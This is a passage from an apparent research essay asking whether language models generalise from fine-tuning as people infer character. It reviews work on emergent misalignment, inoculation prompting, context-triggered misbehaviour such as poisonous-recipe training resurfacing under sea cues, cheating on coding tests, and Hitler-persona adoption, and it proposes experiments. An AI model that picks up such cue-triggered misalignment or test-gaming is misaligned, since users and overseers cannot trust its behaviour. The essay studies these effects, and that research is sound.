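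Reeder's later work on motives suggests which situations people accept as excuses. In 2002, he and three colleagues reported that readers thought better of a provoked aggressor than of one who attacked for personal gain. The situation helped to explain the attack in both cases, but a fairly decent person might hit back when provoked, while attacking for gain suggests selfishness. Kelley's principle, that another cause should weaken the inference, doesn't account for the motive that cause suggests. In 2011, Clayton Critcher and David Dunning found that motives matter for good acts too, since people judge a good act less favourably when they notice that the person could gain from it.

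People also seem less willing to excuse some kinds of immoral act than others. In four studies, Chakroff and Young (2015) found that people attributed impure acts, which violate standards of bodily or spiritual purity, to the person's character more than they did harmful acts. The difference remained when the researchers told participants what in the situation had led to the impure act. It arose partly because impure acts seemed more abnormal, but not because people thought them more wrong or less common. If readers can't imagine an ordinary person doing something under any circumstances, describing the circumstances won't do much to excuse it.

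### Insecure code for a security class

A language model's training examples can also include a reason for bad behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. It didn't become broadly misaligned, perhaps because, as the researchers suggested, the stated purpose explained the code without implying malice.

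The request limited how far the bad behaviour spread, but the model still learned to write insecure code. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with the request wrote insecure code about as often as those trained on the original examples.

### Asking for the bad behaviour

Tan and colleagues turned this idea into a training method called inoculation prompting. They add an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove the instruction when they use the model. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the same method under the same name in a separate paper.

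The simplest demonstration uses a non-moral example. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on maths answers written in capitalised Spanish. If the training instruction said to respond in Spanish, the model later gave 75% of its answers in capitalised English and none in ordinary Spanish. If the instruction asked for capitals instead, 96% of its answers were in ordinary Spanish. The model had seen neither combination during this training. The two traits aren't always separated this clearly, since the 75% fell to 35% when the test prompt no longer asked for concise answers.

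The same team then trained GPT-4.1 on three sets of examples that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, cheating on tasks, and odd tastes such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training greatly reduced misalignment from all three, but the models still wrote insecure code, cheated on similar tasks and expressed odd tastes.

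Insecure-code training caused much less misalignment when the team used an instruction that described the model as writing code with subtle errors. A similar instruction that described it as writing code, without mentioning errors, did not help.

Wichers and colleagues tried the method on cheating in code, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In the coding experiment, they trained a base model entirely on programs that passed the one test shown in the prompt but failed others. When the training prompts asked for such programs, the model cheated less often than one trained without the request. With two of the four instructions, it even solved more problems correctly than before training, probably because it could still learn to follow instructions and write valid code from the bad examples.

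An instruction generally worked better the more it made the model behave badly before training. The correlation was 0.57 for both cheating in code and flattery, 0.69 for toxic replies and 0.90 for the restaurant reviews. This fits Tan and colleagues' explanation that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so the model doesn't have to change as much to produce them.

Language models are usually trained to reduce −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the next word of the training answer. The upward push on that word's score is 1 − p, so it is 0.99 when p is 0.01 but only 0.10 when an instruction raises p to 0.90. Training on a requested bad answer can therefore change a model very little, much as an act with a likelihood ratio near 1 hardly changes a judge's opinion.

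But a judge compares how likely the act is for honest and dishonest people, while the effect of training on an answer depends on how likely that particular model was to give it. How surprising an answer was before training also doesn't easily explain one result. In Wichers and colleagues' coding experiment with a base model, none of the instructions made the original model cheat, yet training with them still reduced cheating. The researchers think the base model hadn't yet learned to follow instructions.

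### Does the context excuse the act or mark where it applies?

An instruction might limit the spread of bad behaviour by excusing it, as the rules of poker excuse bluffing. Or the model might learn to behave badly only in similar contexts. Its behaviour would then depend on the context without being excused by it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested a model that resembled this cook. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were normal recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to eight general questions, but it behaved badly when the researchers changed some of those questions to be about the sea. The table shows three examples they selected.

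| Question | Ordinary version | Sea version |
|---|---|---|
| How to make money quickly | 0% | 4.3% (in the maritime industry) |
| Whom from history to invite to dinner | 0% | 1.4% (a seafood dinner) |
| What to do when bored on a trip | 0% | 8.7% (a fishing trip) |

The rates are low, but the bad answers weren't about poisonous recipes, so the misalignment was still broad within its setting. Nothing about fish justifies giving a poisonous recipe. A context can therefore confine bad behaviour without justifying it, at least when other training examples show good behaviour elsewhere.

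Models may learn to misbehave in different situations from those the researchers intended. *ContextLift* (2026) repeated the recipe training with Qwen2.5-7B and found misaligned answers 5.4% of the time without a cue, 17.8% with a cue about the sea and 25.3% with one about cooking. Its remedy puts contexts from the training data into harmless examples to weaken the link between those contexts and bad behaviour. This reduced misalignment to 1.7% with the sea cue and 2.9% with the cooking cue, but the model still gave misaligned answers to about 70% of new requests like those for the poisonous fish recipes.

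Code can act as a cue too. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. In ordinary tests, models trained on mixtures with up to 90% insecure code gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. But when the researchers asked the model trained on 20% insecure code to put its answers in a Python code template that contained no harmful request, 22.3% were misaligned.

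Results for the security-class model are more mixed. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the security-class examples and again found almost no misalignment in ordinary tests. When the prompt said the user was preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of the model's answers were misaligned, even though the prompt also said the answer would contain no deliberate errors. A model trained on secure code showed almost no misalignment with the same prompt. For GPT-4o trained on the security-class examples, the rate was only 0.3%.

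So the class was partly a cue for bad behaviour in GPT-4.1. But 7.1% is far below the roughly 50% that Betley and colleagues found in ordinary tests after training GPT-4.1 on insecure code without a legitimate request. If the class context had only taught the model when to behave badly, we might expect a much higher rate when that context returned. The comparison is rough, because the prompts differ and the class prompt may not have been similar enough to the training requests to bring out everything the model had learned.

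A model's behavior is harder to excuse as following instructions if it also appears under a cue that means the opposite of the training instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples that included 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography, all in a distinctive format. When asked its name in that format, the model claimed to be Hitler 31% of the time. They also trained it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" added to the training examples. In nine out of ten of these training runs, the model almost never claimed to be Hitler without the instruction. It did so almost every time when the instruction was included again. It also did so at substantial rates when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which can hardly excuse adopting one.

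Tan and colleagues found something similar with a harmless trait. They trained GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a copy of the model that they had told to love owls. The trained model named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10% before training. Telling the model to hate owls during training prevented this increase, but telling it to love birds did not. The word "owl" seems to have mattered more than whether the instruction would explain a love of owls.

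The instruction that described the model as writing code but didn't mention errors failed to confine the misalignment, even though it appeared in every training example. Fish may have worked as a marker because the training data also included normal recipes without fish. When every example has the same context, an instruction may have to be connected to the bad behaviour to confine the misalignment. It could be connected by excusing the behaviour, but the results for owls and Hitler suggest that a much looser connection can be enough.

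Including a reason in each training answer may reduce misalignment a little more. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1, a large open model, to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an instruction to do so. When they tested it with the same instruction, 6.3% of its answers to the general questions were misaligned. The rate was 3.1% when the training answers also included reasoning, such as an explanation that the user wanted a wrong answer. This fits the idea that an excuse makes a bad act reveal less. But the rate was 18.4% with an earlier set of wrong answers, which another model had written without reasoning first. Most of the drop, from 18.4% to 6.3%, therefore happened without any reasoning in the training data, perhaps because of the format of the answers.

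A better test would train two groups of models on the same insecure code but in different contexts. One group would be told that the code was for a security class, and the other that the user worked in a bakery. Both groups would also train on secure code with neither context, so each context would be an equally reliable sign of insecure code. If an excuse matters, mentioning the security class again should bring back misalignment less often than mentioning the bakery.

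Inoculation can be useful even if the context is only a marker. Dubiński and colleagues report that a team at Anthropic found it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in a more realistic form of training, which rewards answers the model has produced itself. They also report that the company had begun to use it for Claude. In a simpler test with wrong trivia answers, GPT-4.1's misalignment when the instruction returned was 21.6% after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own.

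### Demanded acts in people and models

When a situation calls for a bad act, models seem to discount the act more readily than the people in Reeder and Spores' study did. The security class is a poor comparison, because a decent programmer might well write insecure code for students, and people would probably excuse that too. An instruction to be malicious and evil is closer to the 1983 situations, since it encourages bad behaviour without giving a good reason for it. People would probably still think badly of an employee who harmed customers because his manager told him to be evil. But a model trained with that instruction behaves much better in ordinary tests.

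But those tests remove the instruction, so they are more like watching the employee after the manager has left than asking what kind of person he is. Readers who thought he was immoral might still expect him to behave better without the manager's pressure. To compare people with models fairly, researchers would have to ask readers how he would behave with and without the manager.

None of these training experiments closely matches the evidence about how people judge good acts, because none trained a model on morally good answers with and without an instruction demanding them and compared how far the good behaviour spread. The experiment with Spanish and capital letters suggests that such an instruction would limit the spread, because the method worked on traits that are neither good nor bad. If so, a model that learns to be honest only under an instruction to be honest may be less honest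 once the instruction is removed.

Some related work covers good answers that go against an instruction. Wichers and colleagues paired good training answers with requests for bad behaviour and found no significant loss of performance on the main tasks, although one model became worse at following instructions in general. Dubiński and colleagues describe a method by Azarbal and colleagues that collects answers to prompts discouraging misbehaviour, then trains the model as if the prompts had permitted it. This trains the model to resist misbehaviour even when instructions allow it. The result resembles the extra credit people give someone who resists temptation, but it doesn't test whether good behaviour spreads less when the model is told to behave well.

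Researchers could test this with a model that gives harmful responses about half the time. They would train copies of it on the same safe answers to one kind of harmful request, with an instruction to be safe, no instruction, or an instruction to help with anything. If models discount good acts that the situation demands, safe behavior should spread to other requests least in the copies told to be safe and most in those told to help with anything. Other copies would learn harmful answers under the same three conditions. If models follow the pattern that Reeder and Spores found in people, the instruction should greatly affect how far safe answers spread but have little effect on how far harmful ones do. If surprise explains the results, the instruction should affect both.

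## Do models generalise from their own training as people judge one another?

People who learn of a theft expect the thief to lie as well. Training on insecure code can make a language model misbehave in conversations that have nothing to do with code. The human-inference hypothesis connects these two facts by proposing that fine-tuning on an act shifts a model towards the kind of character that human writing associates with the act. If so, the acts that people find most diagnostic of character should have the broadest effects when developers train a model on them.

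Nobody appears to have published a direct test. Such a test would collect people's ratings of how much various acts reveal about a person's character, then check whether those ratings predict how far the effects of training a model on each act spread to its other behaviour. The existing indirect evidence suggests that fine-tuning can change something like a model's character, but not that the change follows people's judgments.

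### What the hypothesis predicts

Suppose, as a simplification, that a model's answers are a mixture of what an honest character and a dishonest character would write, and that each character has a weight. Training on an answer raises the weight of the character more likely to give it. If the model stores the weights in the usual way, the first training step pushes a character's score in proportion to:

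push = P(character | answer) − P(character)

This is also how much a judge who follows Bayes' rule would change their mind. With the earlier invented figures and equal starting weights, a theft moves the model towards dishonesty by 0.95 − 0.50 = 0.45, and a returned wallet moves it towards honesty by 0.64 − 0.50 = 0.14. The theft has about three times the effect. A fair test needs equal starting weights, because if the honest character starts with 99% of the weight, the theft has about 36 times the effect.

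The theft is also less likely. At equal weights, the model gives it a probability of about 0.1, compared with 0.7 for the returned wallet, and training generally changes a model more when the model had given the answer a low probability. Paying for groceries in small coins could be just as unlikely, but training on it would not push the model towards either character.

Real models don't contain a list of two characters, and the hypothesis could fail because fine-tuning might not change anything like a character. Even if it does, a model might have learned which acts go with which character from developers' safety training rather than human writing, or might link them differently than people do.

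### Malicious advice and mistaken advice

Bad advice can come from a malicious adviser or an incompetent one. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-14B on both kinds, using questions about health, careers and car maintenance. One set of answers was simply incorrect. For the others, OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote 6,000 answers in each subject while playing an assistant that was evil, sycophantic or prone to making things up. The researchers then scored the models' answers to other questions from 0 to 100 for malicious or illegal intent.

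Models trained on the evil answers scored much higher than those trained on the incorrect answers, whose scores were close to zero. As a control, Su and colleagues tested the models' general knowledge. Training on the incorrect answers lowered general-knowledge scores, while training on the evil answers hardly changed them, so the malice wasn't a side effect of damage to the models' abilities.

This resembles the division between morality and competence in judgments of people, but the experiment can't show that intent made the difference. GPT-5 was told to make the evil answers overtly malicious and focused on causing suffering, so they were probably more extreme as well as more malicious. The scoring also favoured the evil answers, because it ignored responses that were merely wrong. The lower knowledge scores suggest that the effect of incorrect advice did spread, but as a loss of competence.

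Evil, the most immoral trait, carried over to new subjects less than flattery and fabrication did, although people would presumably find evil acts more revealing. This comparison is rough because each trait had its own scale.

The near-zero result for incorrect advice is also unusual. Wang and colleagues found that every kind of wrong advice they tried made GPT-4o broadly misaligned. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that OLMo 3 7B, a small open model, gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education. Before training, more than 95% of its answers were aligned. These findings could fit the hypothesis, since someone who confidently gives dangerous advice thousands of times seems reckless even if any one answer could be an honest mistake.

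The kind of bad advice may matter too. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on reckless medical advice caused misalignment early, while training on insecure code usually did so only after the model had nearly mastered the task. People would probably learn more about someone's character from reckless advice to a patient than from sloppy code. But medical advice is also closer in content to the questions used to test for misalignment.

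### A persona subspace

A better control keeps the training answers the same and changes only what they reveal about the writer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) includes this comparison for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. It contrasts an inference account, in which bad training data is evidence about who wrote it, with an accumulation account, in which changes to the model that help with the narrow task happen to affect other behaviour.

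Nadaf first looked for a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a speaker's character. The model wrote an answer and then processed it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as carefully cautious. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in activity came from the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf summarised the differences as a subspace, a small set of directions in the model's activity. The subspaces from different domains overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, and about 82% of what they shared was separate from a similar pattern for writing style.

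This persona subspace was present before any training on bad advice. Nadaf tested its effect by removing or adding it. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

| Treatment | Persona subspace | Random control |
|---|---|---|
| Removed throughout training on bad advice | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Added to a model with no bad training, at the largest usable strength | 45.4% | No misalignment |

Without any removal, the model trained on bad advice gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. The controls show that interfering with an arbitrary part of the model's activity doesn't have these effects, although the random subspace, which had the same number of dimensions, may have played a smaller part in the model's normal activity. Removing the persona subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice in the training domain, so Nadaf may have removed the ability to portray any bad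 character rather than whatever makes bad behaviour spread.

To compare intent, Nadaf used insecure code with and without a request that presented it as teaching material. Nadaf calculated the first training step for each version and measured how much it favoured misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated questions. In 69% of 75 groups of prompts, the step favoured misaligned answers more when the request was absent. This fits the hypothesis, since the request gives an innocent reason for the code.

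However, the difference was only about 7% of the effect the two versions had in common, and a training step on harmless chat favoured misaligned answers more than either version did. The trained models' answers also didn't show the difference. Models trained on plain insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the educational version. The study is therefore good evidence that a persona subspace can control misalignment, but weak evidence that a model treats intent as people do. It also used only one model.

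We are usually surer of someone's character if they behave badly in several settings, because no single setting can explain the behaviour. Another of Nadaf's experiments had a similar result. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data across four domains, 26.9% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with an average of 15.4% when all the data came from one domain. The difference could have been due to chance.

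### Does the character come from human writing?

Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that developers had already trained as an assistant, so the subspace might come from that training. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for a source in human writing. They identified patterns of activity that controlled misalignment in four open models, then searched a million web documents for texts connected with those patterns and kept finding stories about villains and domination.

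Training on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from the same content did. A character account can explain this, because people wouldn't normally judge someone villainous for writing about a villain. A simpler explanation is that the questions and answers were closer in format to the tests. Vetter and colleagues suggest that the structure of the answers or their machine-written phrasing mattered.

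*Story Imprinting* (2026) gives more direct support, concluding that assistants absorb traits from human characters who resemble them. In one experiment, the researchers trained an assistant on stories in which a type of character responds to insults with subtly harmful advice, a trait that readers have to infer from events. They then tested whether the assistant showed this trait in new situations.

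A model can also take on a character without fine-tuning. Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave Llama 3.3 70B a prompt of questions and answers containing harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his birthplace and favourite music. After about ten facts, the model claimed to be Hitler, and its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. Similar lists about German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names had almost no effect, perhaps because they didn't fit any familiar character.

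None of the facts about Hitler described anything immoral, but together they were strong evidence of who was speaking. This result fits the idea that a model's behaviour depends on which character best explains the text. It doesn't show that a model would generalise from one theft to a trait such as dishonesty, because Berczi and colleagues used clues to a famous person's identity.

### Evidence against the hypothesis

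The hypothesis doesn't easily explain why training on odd tastes causes emergent misalignment. Honest and dishonest people are presumably about equally likely to enjoy out-of-tune recorder solos, so the way people judge character gives no reason to expect this result. A model might associate perverse tastes with people who are perverse in other ways, but then its associations would differ from ours, and people's ratings of diagnosticity might not predict what it learns.

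Results from base models suggest that emergent misalignment and the side-effect effect have different origins. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model, but the base models tested by Raimondi and colleagues rated harmful and helpful side effects almost equally. If both effects came from the same way of judging people, we would expect them to appear together.

This evidence is limited because the two teams used different base models, and poor use of the rating scale may have hidden a side-effect effect. The hypothesis even predicts emergent misalignment in base models, since they learn from human writing. The contrast is a better reason to doubt that a model's ratings of people in stories show how it will generalise from its own training. Researchers could check by measuring the side-effect effect and emergent misalignment in the same base model.

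Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against explaining misalignment as a shift to an evil persona. Before training, they used a model's internal activity to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After training, the model behaved worst on the closest prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil its answers were. This correlation is somewhat inflated because they averaged over small groups of prompts and reported the best-performing layer of each model.

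In a similar test on unfiltered prompts, models told to be evil showed no consistent relationship with distance (average correlation −0.08). So fine-tuning on bad answers has a different effect from asking for an evil character. This rules out the idea that training makes a model equally evil everywhere, but people don't expect that of one another either. We expect someone who cheats on expenses to be more likely to cheat on taxes than to kick a dog.

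The large effect of the training data's format is harder to explain. When Li and colleagues changed the format of several training sets but kept the content, for example by rewriting medical advice as code, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5%. Telling someone to take a dangerous drug is about as revealing of character in a computer program as in a sentence, so the hypothesis doesn't predict such a large fall.

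Character may affect how a model's behaviour spreads from one area to others, but behaviour can also spread when the training data has nothing to do with morality or character. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, trained a small model on artificial sequences in which every task had two valid answers. They arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned, trained the model to prefer the first, then trained it to give the second in one narrow area. The model began giving the second answer in other areas, particularly when the task was similar. In ordinary language, too, misalignment spread more strongly to prompts with the same task, such as tutoring, than to prompts on the same topic.

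### Rival explanations

Several explanations don't require a model to infer character. Misalignment may depend mainly on training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the training answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that misalignment usually grew as the loss fell. It may also depend on how much training changes the model's parameters. But Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, found that common ways of limiting that change reduced the spread of bad behaviour mainly by making models learn it less well. Changing only the later layers, by contrast, reduced the spread of unsafe behaviour even in models that had learned it well, so the location of the change may matter more than its size. Finally, there may be more ways of being bad than good, in which case almost any change to a well-behaved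 model is likely to make it worse.

### A test from a neutral start

A fair test would start with a model that behaves morally about half the time and solves about half the problems it is capable of solving. The problems should be within its ability because training on a few thousand worked solutions can't easily give a model an ability it lacks, although it can make the model use one it has. Researchers would then train separate copies on moral, immoral, skilful and inept answers. The inept answers should be careless mistakes, because the competence reversal depends on able people sometimes making them.

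People would first rate how good or bad each act was, so that researchers could choose equally extreme good and bad ones. The four sets of answers would also need the same average training loss at the start, the same format and the same length. Length matters because Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *An Emergent Mirage* that an apparently rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared once they controlled for length.

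Researchers would train four more copies on the same answers, but with an instruction to give them. The instruction should offer a reward but no good excuse, since people readily excuse a theft at gunpoint. Researchers would test every copy with and without the instruction, in case the model had only learned when to behave in a certain way. They should repeat each training run several times and include copies trained on neutral answers.

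A measure of spread should treat improvement and deterioration alike:

spread = change in log odds outside the training domain / change in log odds inside it

If training raises good answers from 50% to 90% in the training domain and from 50% to 60% elsewhere, the spread, a ratio of changes in log-odds, is 0.41/2.20, or about 18%. The researchers would measure moral behaviour in other domains after moral or immoral training, and performance on other kinds of problem after skilful or inept training. It is also important to compare copies that have learned the training behaviour equally well, as Mukherjee and colleagues showed.

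The table gives invented results that would support each explanation. A dash means that the explanation makes no clear prediction.

| Training answers | Human-like inference | Surprise alone | More ways of being bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral, freely chosen | 10% | 25% | 10% |
| Immoral, freely chosen | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Skilful, freely chosen | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Inept, freely chosen | 10% | 25% | 40% |
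| Moral, demanded | 3% | 10% | – |
| Immoral, demanded | 38% | 10% | – |
| Skilful, demanded | 38% | 10% | – |
| Inept, demanded | 3% | 10% | – |

The results for competence are the most useful because they can separate two explanations, human-like inference and the greater variety of bad behaviour. Both predict that the effects of training on immoral acts will spread further than those of training on moral acts, but only human-like inference predicts that the effects of training on skilful acts will spread further than those of training on inept ones. If the effects of training on immoral and inept acts both spread further than those of their opposites, that would count against human-like inference.

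If surprise alone matters, the four sets of freely chosen answers should spread equally, because the researchers matched their starting loss. A demand makes any answer less surprising, so it should reduce the spread of all four. If models generalise as people judge, a demand should reduce the spread much less for immoral and skilful acts than for moral and inept ones. A reward can explain a good deed, and it can explain an inept act because a clever person can fail on purpose. It does little to explain a theft or a solved problem.

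Researchers can easily measure how much each copy's parameters changed. If immoral training changed the parameters more and generalised more widely, researchers could compare copies whose parameters had changed by the same amount. The human pattern should remain in this comparison if inference explains it.

### Predicting spread from people's ratings

The same idea could predict results across many existing training sets. People would read examples from each set and estimate how likely an honest person and a dishonest person would be to give such answers. The raters would judge human writers and know nothing about what happened to the models. Researchers could then fit a formula such as:

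spread = a + b × ln(likelihood ratio) + c × extremity + d × starting loss + e × distance from the test questions

The hypothesis predicts that b is positive even when the formula includes the other factors. If b were 0.10, for example, training on a theft (ratio 20) would spread about 14 percentage points further than training on keeping a wallet (ratio 5). Researchers should fit the formula on some training sets and test it on others. Skill would need a separate formula based on what able and unable people do.

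The most informative training sets would separate an act's diagnosticity from its harm. An honest misdiagnosis can kill a patient but reveal little about the doctor's morals, while stealing a few coins from a charity box does little damage but reveals a lot about the thief's. If how broadly a model generalises depends on harm, training on the misdiagnosis should have broader effects. If it follows people's judgments of character, training on the theft should. Odd tastes would be another good test, since raters would probably consider them neither harmful nor diagnostic.

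Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) did something similar in *Alignment Forecasting*, using ratings by language models. One model examined each training set, and another rated how coherently and deliberately the set pushed towards each of 16 kinds of bad behaviour. A set's highest rating correlated at 0.79 with the number of kinds that became more common after training. This suggests that someone who reads the data can partly predict how far its effects will spread. But some of the 32 sets were harmless, so the correlation may largely reflect the difference between harmful and harmless data. The ratings also came from models and concerned the effects of training, not what an act reveals about a person.

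Chen and colleagues asked leading models directly whether training would cause a given failure, and the models predicted poorly. Claude Fable 5 was right 51.0% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. A system that combined the ratings with other information was right 69.7% of the time. A model's stated expectations may therefore be an unreliable guide to what it will learn.

Researchers could instead calculate a likelihood ratio from the model before fine-tuning. They would measure the probability the model assigns to an answer after an instruction describing the writer as dishonest, then divide it by the probability after an instruction describing the writer as honest. If the model's ratios and people's ratios both predicted how far the trained behaviour spread, that would be good evidence for the human-inference hypothesis. If only the model's ratios did, fine-tuning might still work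 by changing a character, but the model's links between acts and character would differ from people's.
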